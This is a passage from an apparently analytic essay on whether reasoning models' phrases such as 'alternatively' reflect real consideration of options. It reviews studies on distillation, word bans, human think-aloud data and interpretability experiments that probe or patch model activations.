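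Reviewing rejected options is most useful when it brings in something the first choice did not take into account. R1's review of the Python question did this when it considered the difference between versions. In the "New World Order" trace, checking the four options once would have been reasonable in case one was a better match, but the second and third passes could add little unless R1 recalled something new. Similarly, when a model names alternatives without developing them, a brief mention may be enough if its answer is reliable, but if it is only leaning toward that answer, it may be skipping the argument that would have changed it.

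## Is naming alternatives a habit of wording?

A brief mention of an alternative may be a quick check, but it may also be a phrase the model has learned to write at certain points. Training text clearly affects how often such phrases appear. In the chemistry experiments on model distillation, Qwen3-8B almost stopped backtracking after training on text with very little of it. It is harder to find out whether a model that has learned to write "alternatively" has also learned to consider alternatives.

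### Where the word comes from

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (May 2025) compared several models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers distilled one by training it on R1's responses to 920 old AIME problems, including the roughly 15% that R1 got wrong. Other teams had trained the rest by reinforcement learning alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

On the 2024 AIME, the distilled model often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does. DAPO-32B, the most accurate of the reinforcement-learning models on that test, rarely used these words and almost never wrote "alternatively". The base model hardly used them either. Reinforcement learning changed how often the model used some mathematical terms, but it did not make a rare word like "alternatively" common.

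The distilled model therefore seems to have got the word from R1. But a model can change its approach without using the word. ORZ-32B, another of the reinforcement-learning models, wrote one trace as a long list of numbered steps, and step 36 is headed "Going back to the coordinates and distance". When the researchers had GPT-4o count the times each model tried a new idea or perspective, the reinforcement-learning models had lower counts than the distilled model, but their counts were above zero.

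The result may also depend on the base model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was also trained with reinforcement learning alone, did begin to explore alternatives. Its base model had 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as Qwen2.5-32B.

The distilled model solved 61.2% of the 2024 AIME problems, and DAPO-32B solved 50.6%. The researchers attribute the difference to the distilled model's more flexible reasoning, but that model could also have learned useful mathematical methods from R1's responses, and it wrote responses 77% longer than DAPO-32B's.

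### Copying the form of reasoning

Small distilled models sometimes produce phrases such as "Alternatively" without making progress. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this "formalistic long-time thinking" and prints three examples, none of which reaches a final answer. In one, the user asks how to say that you study computer science without using the words "computer" or "science". The model gives a reasonable description, then continues with "Alternatively, I think another angle is", "Wait, perhaps I could say that" and "Alternatively, I should also consider". The printed trace is abridged, so some of these openings may have led to suggestions.

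In another example, the model has to translate a Chinese greeting. It reaches a good translation, "Hello, I'm happy to help you. How can I assist you?", but then writes "Wait" and "Alternatively" again and never submits it.

These examples show that the failure occurs but not how often. Yin and colleagues report rates of ineffective output for models they trained on their own data, in which they varied the length of the preferred solutions. On instructions in Chinese, training on short solutions instead of long ones lowered the rate from 32.3% to 1.9%. On AIME problems, it raised the rate from 51.7% to 60.0%. Long examples can evidently teach a model to keep writing to no purpose, but training on short ones did not always reduce ineffective output.

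#### Whether length follows difficulty

If a distilled model has learned more than its teacher's style, it should write more when a problem requires more work. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* with problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgement, measuring difficulty by the time people needed. The average correlation between people's times and the length of a model's reasoning, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for six models distilled from it, and 0.53 for six ordinary models of the same families and sizes as the distilled ones. Distillation therefore seems to have weakened an existing correlation.

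Hu and colleagues conclude that distilled models inflate their output by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. Their own correlations contradict this. If a model multiplied the length $C$ of every response by the same factor $k$, then

$$\log(kC)=\log k+\log C.$$

Adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation, so uniform inflation could not have lowered this one from 0.53 to 0.34. The factor comes from comparing models by their average number of tokens per unit of accuracy, so it is weak evidence about individual problems. The lower correlation suggests that distilled models add their extra text in the wrong places.

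Some of that extra text was useful, since the distilled models averaged 90.0% accuracy and the ordinary ones 85.7%. A problem that takes people a long time may also be easy for a model. The researchers had every model pick its most probable token at each step. DeepSeek recommends some randomness for its distilled models, so this choice may have affected the lengths.

The study measures length and does not count alternatives. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* provides a rough comparison. GPT-4o counted 5.44 new ideas or perspectives per response from the distilled model on MATH-500 and 7.86 on the harder 2024 AIME. But the AIME responses were more than three times as long, so the rate per 1,000 tokens fell from about 1.3 to 0.6. The model may have worked longer on each idea when the problem was hard, or GPT-4o may have missed more ideas in long responses. Either way, the higher count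 on harder problems is weak evidence that the model names alternatives because the problem requires them.

### Evidence that the wording has an effect

Wording that a model copied from another model can still influence what it does next. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for the internal source of words such as "alternatively" in Qwen models distilled from R1. They used a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of two models into a shared set of features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that becomes active on certain kinds of text.

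To find out which model a feature mainly belongs to, they compared the size of its vector $W_k$ in the distilled model with its size in the base model:

$$r_k=\frac{\lVert W_k^{\text{distilled}}\rVert_1}{\lVert W_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1},\qquad \mathrm{NRN}_k=\frac{r_k}{1+r_k}.$$

A feature's normalized relative norm (NRN) is 0.5 if it is equally strong in the base and distilled models, and approaches 1 if it exists only in the distilled model. Baek and Tegmark zeroed the features that were most often active on "Alternatively" and had an NRN above 0.5. The distilled model's score for the word dropped sharply, while the base model's score barely changed.

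The contrast between the models is partly a result of how the researchers chose the features. An NRN above 0.5 means a feature is stronger in the distilled model, so removing it takes more away from that model. The researchers also measured only the score of the word "alternatively". The distilled model has clearly developed features that promote this word, but the test can't show whether, without them, the model would consider fewer approaches or get fewer answers right.

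Baek and Tegmark came closer to testing this when they strengthened a single feature connected with drawing conclusions. They asked the model for the next number after 16, 32 and 48. The unaltered model found 64, raised the possibility of a multiplication rule, tried it and eventually returned to 64. With the feature strengthened, the model identified the constant difference of 16, added it to 48 and answered 64. The unaltered model did try another rule, though the problem was too easy for the attempt to matter.

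#### Changing the first word

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) inserted a word at the start of a trace and let the model continue. They tested small models distilled from R1 on four sets of mathematics problems. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to long traces with backtracking and checks, while "To" tended to produce a direct solution. Accuracy varied by up to 20% depending on the opening, and length varied by a factor of up to 5.8. The longer traces were generally more accurate on these problems.

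In one example, the problem is to add 66 and 50 in base 7. Without intervention, R1-Distill-Llama-8B began with "First", made a carrying mistake and answered 116. When the researchers made it begin with "Okay", it planned to convert the numbers to base 10 and added, "Or maybe I can add them directly in base-7 without converting." It did the conversion first, then tried the direct method, and got the correct answer, 146, from both. A reader who stopped before the second calculation would have counted the direct method as an unexplored alternative.

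The same opening led to a wrong answer on a recall question. Asked for the capital of Greece, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered Athens when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", it first gave Athens as the capital, then expressed doubt and considered Thessaloniki. Near the end, the model wrote "Alternatively, I could think about the layout of Greece", but it only repeated its earlier claim that the capital is in the south before choosing Thessaloniki.

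A word like "Okay" carries no information about the problem, so its effect must come from what usually follows it in the training text. DeepSeek trained these models on a mixture of R1's exploratory traces and direct solutions from an ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3. The first word seems to determine which of the two styles the model uses, and naming alternatives is part of the exploratory style.

#### Learning choices without the reasons

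Nguyen and colleagues argue that models pick up such arbitrary cues when their training text shows a choice but not the reason for it. They trained two small models on puzzles with two chains of equations, only one of which leads to the variable in the question. The training solutions followed the right chain from the start. The models became highly confident about which chain to follow, even when they were wrong, and changing the order of the equations could change their choice.

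The researchers then added a sentence to each training solution that justified the choice by listing the variables on the path to the answer. One of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved 93% of problems on a single attempt and nearly all within 32. Listing the path requires finding it first, so the added sentence does more than explain the choice. The result still suggests how a habit of dropping alternatives could spread. If a teacher model's traces drop ideas without a stated reason, a student model can learn when to abandon an idea without learning how to judge one.

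### Suppressing the words

If "alternatively" were only a verbal habit, banning it should shorten traces without changing the answers. Wang, Feng and colleagues reported roughly this result in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (June 2025). Their method, NoWait, makes 17 words almost impossible to write, including "wait", "alternatively", "another", "maybe" and "check". It blocks them throughout the trace, while the thought-switching penalty only discourages such words early in each thought.

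| Model | Test | Accuracy without and with the ban | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | 14,142 → 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% → 69.3% | 15,161 → 11,185 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% → 83.3% | 12,720 → 10,732 |
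| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 |

Traces became 14% to 31% shorter, and accuracy did not clearly change. The researchers ran each test five times, so a difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy is 3 responses out of 150.

The models still checked their work under the ban. On one problem from the AMC, an easier competition than the AIME, Qwen3-32B without the ban derived much the same algebra five times, using phrases such as "let me check again" and "perhaps another way". Under the ban, it discarded a false root at once and checked its solution against both equations. On this problem, "perhaps another way" had mostly introduced repetition, and the model made the checks that mattered without the banned words.

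The savings came with lower accuracy on some tasks with images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking used 60% fewer tokens on EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) criticizes NoWait because suppressing every reflection word can disrupt the reasoning.

#### Why distilled models lose more

When Wang, Feng and colleagues banned the words, the smaller Qwen3 models, which learned by distillation, lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME. The researchers attribute the losses to the training method, but size could also explain them, since these models have 4 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-32B has 32 billion.

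Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a large distilled model lost accuracy too. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* banned the words that its distilled 32-billion-parameter model used much more often than DAPO-32B. The distilled model's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on the 2024 AIME but only from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. A similar ban in *SteadyThought* fits this pattern, since R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B lost accuracy and Qwen3-32B did not.

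Distilled models may depend more on the words because they learned to reason by imitating text in which a new attempt usually follows "wait" or "alternatively". Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model words its reasoning. But the bans also cover common words, including "but", "now" and "me", so some of the loss may come from forcing a model to write unnatural sentences.

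When the researchers banned the words that the distilled 32-billion-parameter model usually used to signal a change of direction, it still signaled one in other ways. GPT-4o counted 4.39 new ideas or perspectives per response on the 2024 AIME, down from 7.86 without the ban. In one response, the model switched to Chinese to write that its method might take a long time and that a better one might exist, so it had clearly learned more than a particular English word. But the printed excerpt doesn't say what the better method is. The model may have learned to announce a new idea, in whatever language was available, whether or not it had one.

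#### Suppressing only the hesitant ones

A selective approach may keep more of the useful reconsideration. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined passages in which a model reconsiders its work only to confirm it. The first words of these passages had lower probability than those of other reflections. The researchers therefore suppressed "wait" only where it had a low probability, which shortened the output and maintained performance. They acknowledge that this may also remove useful reflections, but found that other, more probable words could still introduce one when needed.

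This suggests that not every "wait" comes from the same process. Models usually sample their tokens at random, so a model can write an unlikely word that starts a pointless check. A different sample might have gone straight to the next step.

### How people sound when they think aloud

People also mention ideas and then drop them. Psychologists study this by asking people to say whatever comes to mind as they solve a problem. If people drop ideas even when they reason well, an undeveloped alternative in a model's chain of thought is not by itself a sign that naming it was only a habit of wording.

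Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 1,346 spoken traces from people with 450 written traces from 15 models on the same 30 problems. The problems ranged from short stories with a definite answer to open-ended cases, such as working out why a friend is slow to reply to messages. GPT-4.1 scored each trace from 0 (absent) to 2 (present) for 28 elements of reasoning, and the researchers adjusted the scores for length:

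| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Choosing and exploring strategies | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Checking steps | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Awareness of one's own knowledge and ability | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Models' traces showed more backtracking and exploration of strategies than people's, but these scores don't count alternatives. The maximum score is 2, even for a trace that backtracks 20 times, and there is no separate category for ideas that a person mentions but doesn't pursue. The backtracking scores also differed from the usual pattern on competition mathematics. Models' scores were higher in correct traces (0.34) than in incorrect ones (0.13), while people's scores were about the same in correct and incorrect traces. However, the problems differ in type, so the difference in models' scores may arise because they backtrack less on open-ended problems and also fail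 them more often.

#### Nearly 5,000 attempts at the 24 puzzle

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing the 24 puzzle, with three minutes for each set of numbers. After removing silent and irrelevant recordings, they had 4,947 attempts by 541 people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet converted the transcripts into search graphs, which matched human annotators' graphs less closely than the annotators' graphs matched each other.

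People tried more operations in failed attempts than in successful ones, much as models switch more in wrong answers. Part of this difference arises because an attempt ended as soon as the player entered a correct solution, while someone who was stuck could keep trying for the full three minutes.

People sometimes failed because they never raised the option they needed. They solved 20% of the problems that require division and 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem never tried dividing. A count of named and dropped options would miss these unraised options, as it missed the product 7 × 8 in the invented trace on 4, 7, 8 and 8.

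Wurgaft and colleagues don't report how many options people named but didn't pursue, but a researcher could estimate this from their graphs. Each graph records operations in order, so the researcher could count the positions that a player reached and never developed. This estimate would miss vaguer ideas such as "There has to be some multiplication here", which suggests an approach but doesn't match any operation in the graph.

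#### What a spoken report leaves out

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the standard account of such reports. They treated what people say as data from which a researcher can infer the process of thought, not as a complete record of it. Li, Kargupta and colleagues cite them for the point that people tend to leave well-practised steps unsaid. An experienced player might say "seven times four", see at a glance that the remaining eights can't make a 4, and move on without mentioning the reason. The transcript would look the same if the player had lost interest in the idea.

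Speaking might also change how people think. In the 24 puzzle study, people who thought aloud took about 7 seconds longer per problem than a silent group and solved 49% of problems, compared with the silent group's 53%. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.067), and the same problems were hard for both groups. An earlier analysis of 94 studies, which Wurgaft and colleagues cite, found no evidence that prompting people to think aloud changes their behaviour.

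A model's trace is different because the model uses the text it has already written to generate the rest, so the trace is part of the process that produces the answer. An omission in a trace is therefore not evidence of unspoken thought in the way it can be for an expert. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether a model can assess an option internally.

#### Simulated students

Models can also write text meant to sound like someone thinking aloud. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks by ten students working on chemistry problems and asked GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, to play a novice and produce the next remark. The model's remarks were longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. Giving the model more information about the problem made its remarks even more coherent.

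The students were often brief. After one said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 began with "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and went through the whole problem. It used the same opening after a student said "Let's get the second hint". A model can evidently sound as if it is working something out by using a stock phrase that has little to do with the situation. But GPT-4.1 was playing a part, while a reasoning model uses its trace to find an answer, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether those traces are empty.

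None of the three human studies measures how often people name an option without exploring it, so there is no basis for saying that models do this more often than people do.

### Telling an empty phrase from a brief consideration

The content after the phrase is the easiest thing to check. "Alternatively, I think another angle is" names no specific step, while "alternatively, 7 × 4 = 28" gives one that a reader can assess. An alternative that only repeats an earlier point, like the one about the layout of Greece, also adds nothing, even though it is a complete sentence.

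Later text can provide stronger evidence. If the model returns to the idea, gives a specific reason against it or uses part of it in another approach, the mention played a part in the reasoning. The model that returned to direct addition in base 7 had clearly not suggested it merely out of habit. But if the idea never comes up again, we can't tell from that alone whether the mention mattered, and the same is true of spoken reports.

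Researchers can also test the word separately from the idea. They could delete "alternatively" from the invented trace but keep 7 × 4 = 28, or keep the word and replace the product with another, then have the model continue each version many times. If only the word affects the continuations, it is acting as a cue to change direction, much as "Okay" selects a style. If the product affects them too, the model is using the content of the alternative. The bans described above can't distinguish these cases because they remove words but leave the model free to change its ideas as well.

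The most informative test compares good and bad alternatives. A researcher could replace 7 × 4 = 28, which can't lead to a solution, with 7 × 8 = 56, which can. A model that briefly considers the alternatives it names should develop 56 more often than 28, while one that writes such lines out of habit should drop both about equally often. The test would need many puzzles, because a model might prefer 56 for an unrelated reason. A consistent preference for the workable option across those puzzles would show that even a few words can reflect a judgement.

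## Can a model weigh an alternative without writing it out?

If a model consistently develops 7 × 8 = 56 and drops 7 × 4 = 28 without writing down a reason, it must be evaluating the two products internally. The model may therefore have briefly evaluated an alternative that looks unexplored in the trace. The trace alone can't show whether it did, because the text would be the same if the model had moved on without evaluating it.

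### Within one word and across many

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. At every position, each layer reads and updates a shared set of activations called the residual stream. The stream's final state determines the scores of the possible next tokens, and the rest of what the layers computed never appears in the text.

Once the model has written "7 × 4 = 28", its layers could check whether the two remaining eights make a 4. There are only four operations, and the layers could try them in parallel. None of them makes 4, so the score for continuing with 28 would fall and the score for a word such as "or" would rise, and a reader would see only the "or".

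An assessment can also extend over several words, because layers at later positions can use what layers at earlier positions computed. But information only moves upwards through the layers. A result from layer 20 can reach layer 21 at the next word, but not layer 5. Unless the model writes something down, a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one can't be longer than the number of layers. A written word enters at the first layer, so a new chain can start from it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes written reasoning as an external memory. It also reports that models often follow several routes at once, for example by trying to answer directly from the question while working through the written steps.

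The words a model writes while it weighs an alternative need not be about that alternative. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks. A model could therefore still be assessing 28 after it has started writing about 8 ÷ 8.

#### How far ahead a model can look

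*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how much planning fits into the processing of a single token. Its test graphs had several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. The model received the list of connections and the end point of one branch, and had to name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model had to trace the connections along the whole branch.

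Without writing out the steps, a small model trained from scratch solved problems of up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved problems of up to five. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven with its written reasoning turned off. Larger models handled extra branches much better than extra steps. Models trained to write out the steps learned 20-step problems in only 20 training updates.

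Seven steps is not a fixed limit. The researchers counted any result reliably above guessing as a success, and they cite earlier work in which small models reached at least 15 steps after training that included easier problems. Still, the results suggest that a model could plausibly check a dropped alternative without writing it out if the check takes very few steps, such as whether two eights make a 4. A proof by induction usually takes many more, so a model that writes "we could also try induction" and moves on has probably judged at most whether induction looks promising.

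### Three claims about unwritten alternatives

Information about an alternative is present if researchers can read it from the model's activations. The model uses that information if changing it changes what the model does. The model is searching only if it assesses several alternatives and those assessments determine which one it pursues.

Presence is the easiest to show but also the easiest to overrate. The activations after "28" contain the numbers in the puzzle, and a powerful enough probe could compute from them that 24 can't be reached, even if the model never computed this itself. Wang therefore treats probe results as only suggestive unless an intervention supports them.

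Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment testing whether a concept present in a model's activations affects its answer. The researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer", they found a pattern for "soccer" in its activations. To check whether the pattern only reflected a choice made elsewhere in the network, they replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", and Claude answered "rugby".

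They found such patterns with a method called the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full account, defines it through the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average covers 1,000 prompts and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation gives a list of words that activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

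The lens also detected unwritten steps towards an answer. When the researchers gave Claude a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the activations but not in the text. When they replaced it with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, Claude worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

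Claude can evidently use an idea that it never writes down. But it needed "spider" to reach its answer, so this example doesn't show that a model can consider an alternative and decide against it without writing it down. The basic form of the lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss an alternative such as "similar triangles".

### Candidate rhymes

Poetry is a closer parallel to dropped alternatives, because several words can complete a rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model ended its line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had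 also shaped the words before it.

Information about both candidates was therefore present, and the model used the plan for "rabbit". It switched to "habit" when "rabbit" was removed, but this doesn't show that it had compared two possible lines. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and "carrot" makes "rabbit" more likely, so the model could have settled on the word with the stronger association without any search. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some.

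Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model. They tested a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Like Cox and colleagues, they steered each model with an average difference in activations, in this case between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another. They added this difference at only one token, near the end of the first line.

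Most models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Gemma2 9B, for example, had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose the planned rhyme more often than chance, so it had written the earlier words to lead to that rhyme.

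Planning a rhyme thus seems common even in small models. But the method replaces one plan with another, so it provides evidence that models use the plan they follow, not whether they had considered other rhymes.

### Paths the model did not take

At many points in a reasoning trace, a different word would have changed the reasoning that followed. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) locates these points by resampling. At each token, the researchers substitute other likely tokens, have the model complete each version several times and record the answers. In GPT-3.5's responses, a single token sometimes took the model from low to high confidence in an answer.

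*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether a model's activations reflect the other paths. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. Llama-3.2 3B calculated the cost correctly but then wrote "loss", which made "3% loss" its likely answer. The researchers could steer the activations towards the right answer fairly often before that word, but almost always failed after it.

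This suggests that the right answer remained possible until the model wrote "loss". But that word would make an answer of "3% profit" unlikely whatever the activations had contained. To test whether Llama's activations contained information beyond the text, Zur and colleagues trained two probes to predict how likely Llama was to reach each answer. One used Llama's activations, and the other used those of Gemma-2 2B as it processed the same text. If Llama's activations contained nothing more than the text, the two probes should have done about equally well.

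The probe on Llama had an error of 0.11 and the probe on Gemma 0.19, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. The text therefore contained most of the information, though Llama's activations seemed to add some. The comparison covered only ten problems, and Gemma may have represented the text less well because it is the smaller model. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out tokens that apparently came from the same traces as the training tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a trace often have nearly the same distribution of answers.

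These results modestly support the claim that information about other paths is present in the model. They provide little evidence about whether the model uses it, because the steering added an outside signal and did not remove one the model already had. The likelihood of reaching an answer is also different from a judgement of its merits, since a model may be unlikely to return to a good idea precisely because it never assessed it.

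### Right answers from failed chains

A trace that ends in a wrong answer might still have contained what the model needed to reach the right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (April 2026). They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary chat models that reason step by step when prompted, and problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions.

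The researchers ran each question twice, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They copied the activations of one token, at one layer, from the first run into the last position of the second, and the model continued from there. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half of the layers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
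| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one copied state gave the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

For Llama, at least one copied state worked in 205 of the 211 wrong traces. The researchers conclude that a failed chain often still contains the information needed to solve the problem.

The last row of the table is a very lenient measure. A trace of 150 tokens with 16 layers gives 2,400 attempts. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. As a control, the researchers replaced successful states with random ones of the same magnitude, and 20.7% still produced the right answer, so the content of the states mattered for most of the successes but not for about a fifth of them. The share of attempts that succeeded is more informative. In Llama's wrong traces the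 median share was 8.1%, and a randomly chosen correct trace had a higher share than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time.

A copied state may also restart the reasoning without containing a solution. In one question, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. Llama's original chain multiplied 200 by 0.145 and got 29 pears. After the researchers copied a state from the word "find", the model wrote a new solution that calculated the 90 extra pears and reached the correct total of 490. The copied state might have contained the right method, or it might only have switched the model from answering directly to reasoning step by step.

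Other results fit the second explanation. The model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning after the copy, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only an answer. States from the first quarter of a trace worked best, although the model had done the least work by then. Researchers could measure what the states contribute by comparing these results with those from a second attempt at written reasoning on the same failed problems.

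The study shows that moving a state from a failed chain into another run can affect the answer. It doesn't show that, in the original run, the model used the information in that state or considered and rejected the right solution.

### Candidates in a model that loops

Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters, can go over a problem repeatedly before it writes a word. Two opening layers process the text, a block of four layers then runs many times, and two closing layers produce the next token. If $R$ is the repeated block and $C$ the closing part, then

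$$h_i=R(h_{i-1}),\qquad p_i=\mathrm{softmax}(C(h_i)).$$

Huginn's training varied the number of passes, so $p_i$ is the prediction the model would make if it stopped after pass $i$. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (February 2026), Cui and Ye used these predictions to follow the probabilities of four answer options over 30 passes. They wrote 260 questions and presented each one 25 times, varying the order of the options.

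The probability was spread almost evenly at first and then gathered on one option. When asked how to classify starfish, for example, the model first gave the highest probability to "fish" and later to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. Among these, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, and the new option was correct 52% of the time.

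The model also took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. When the researchers replaced the correct option with another wrong one, the model never settled.

#### Whether this is search

Cui and Ye call the process "search" and report that cases with backtracking were 34% more accurate than the rest. If that is a relative difference, the cases without backtracking were right about 39% of the time. The two groups may have involved different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that backtracking improved the answers.

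The figures on abandoned options also include no correct answers. The closest wrong option accounts for 72%, the next for 22% and the least similar for 6%, which adds up to 100%. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer or the researchers left those cases out. If they left them out, the figures don't show the harm that backtracking can do. The chance rate for the closest wrong option would also be a third, not the quarter that Cui and Ye use, though 72% is well above both.

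The changing probabilities show that information about several candidates is present, and the model probably uses it, because each pass builds on the last. But they don't show how one candidate becomes more probable than another. The early passes might match words in the question and the later ones retrieve the fact, without the model ever testing "fish" and finding a reason to reject it.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn's internal passes and found little. If the model worked through 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result 6 should become prominent before the final result 7. Instead, both rose quickly, and the final result was ahead from early on. What the researchers could read from the model's internal states also depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. On GSM8K, raising the number of passes from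 4 to 32 increased accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, while written reasoning brought it to at least 24.9%. Huginn may therefore be able to choose among options in its internal passes but not work through a calculation there.

These results don't carry over directly to models that reason in text. These models run each layer once per token, so they can't revise a judgement by sending it through the same layers again before writing the next token.

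#### Room for several candidates

Another kind of model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, without choosing a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a written step commits the model to one continuation, while an unwritten state could in principle combine several. Some researchers have therefore argued that Coconut, a model of this kind, explores many branches in parallel.

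*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested this with small versions of Coconut and a similar model, CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed every unwritten step. The models had learned to solve the puzzles without those steps, so their answers can't have depended on a search within them. On arithmetic problems, the models did need the steps, and the researchers could often decode an ordinary step-by-step solution from them.

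### A test for a dismissed alternative

None of these experiments tested an alternative that a reasoning model wrote in its trace and then dropped. The 24 puzzle would suit such a test, because a program like Li and colleagues' can compute which first steps can still lead to a solution. Researchers would need many traces in which a model writes a product such as 28 or 56 and immediately drops it.

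Researchers could first train a probe on the activations just after the product to predict whether 24 is still reachable, and test it on new sets of numbers. The probe would have to beat one trained on another model's activations for the same text, to show that the information isn't only in the text. Han and colleagues objected that probes for the final answer may only detect the next word, so this probe would also have to detect more than that.

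The next step would be to swap the patterns for "reachable" and "unreachable" without changing the text, then have the model continue many times. If the model uses the assessment, it should now develop 28 more often and 56 less often. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect. Both versions should have the same token budget, since Wang stresses that extra computation alone can improve answers.

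A successful exchange wouldn't establish that the model searches, because it might have learned from other puzzles that 28 and two eights are a poor combination. To show that it searches, researchers would have to find the intermediate results, such as 8 − 8 = 0, and alter one so that the eights appear to make 4. If the model then treated 28 as workable and stayed with it instead of turning to 8 ÷ 8, its choice would depend on an unwritten calculation. If only exchanging the overall judgement had an effect, the model would be recognising bad lines without working them out, which can still be a sensible way to prune.
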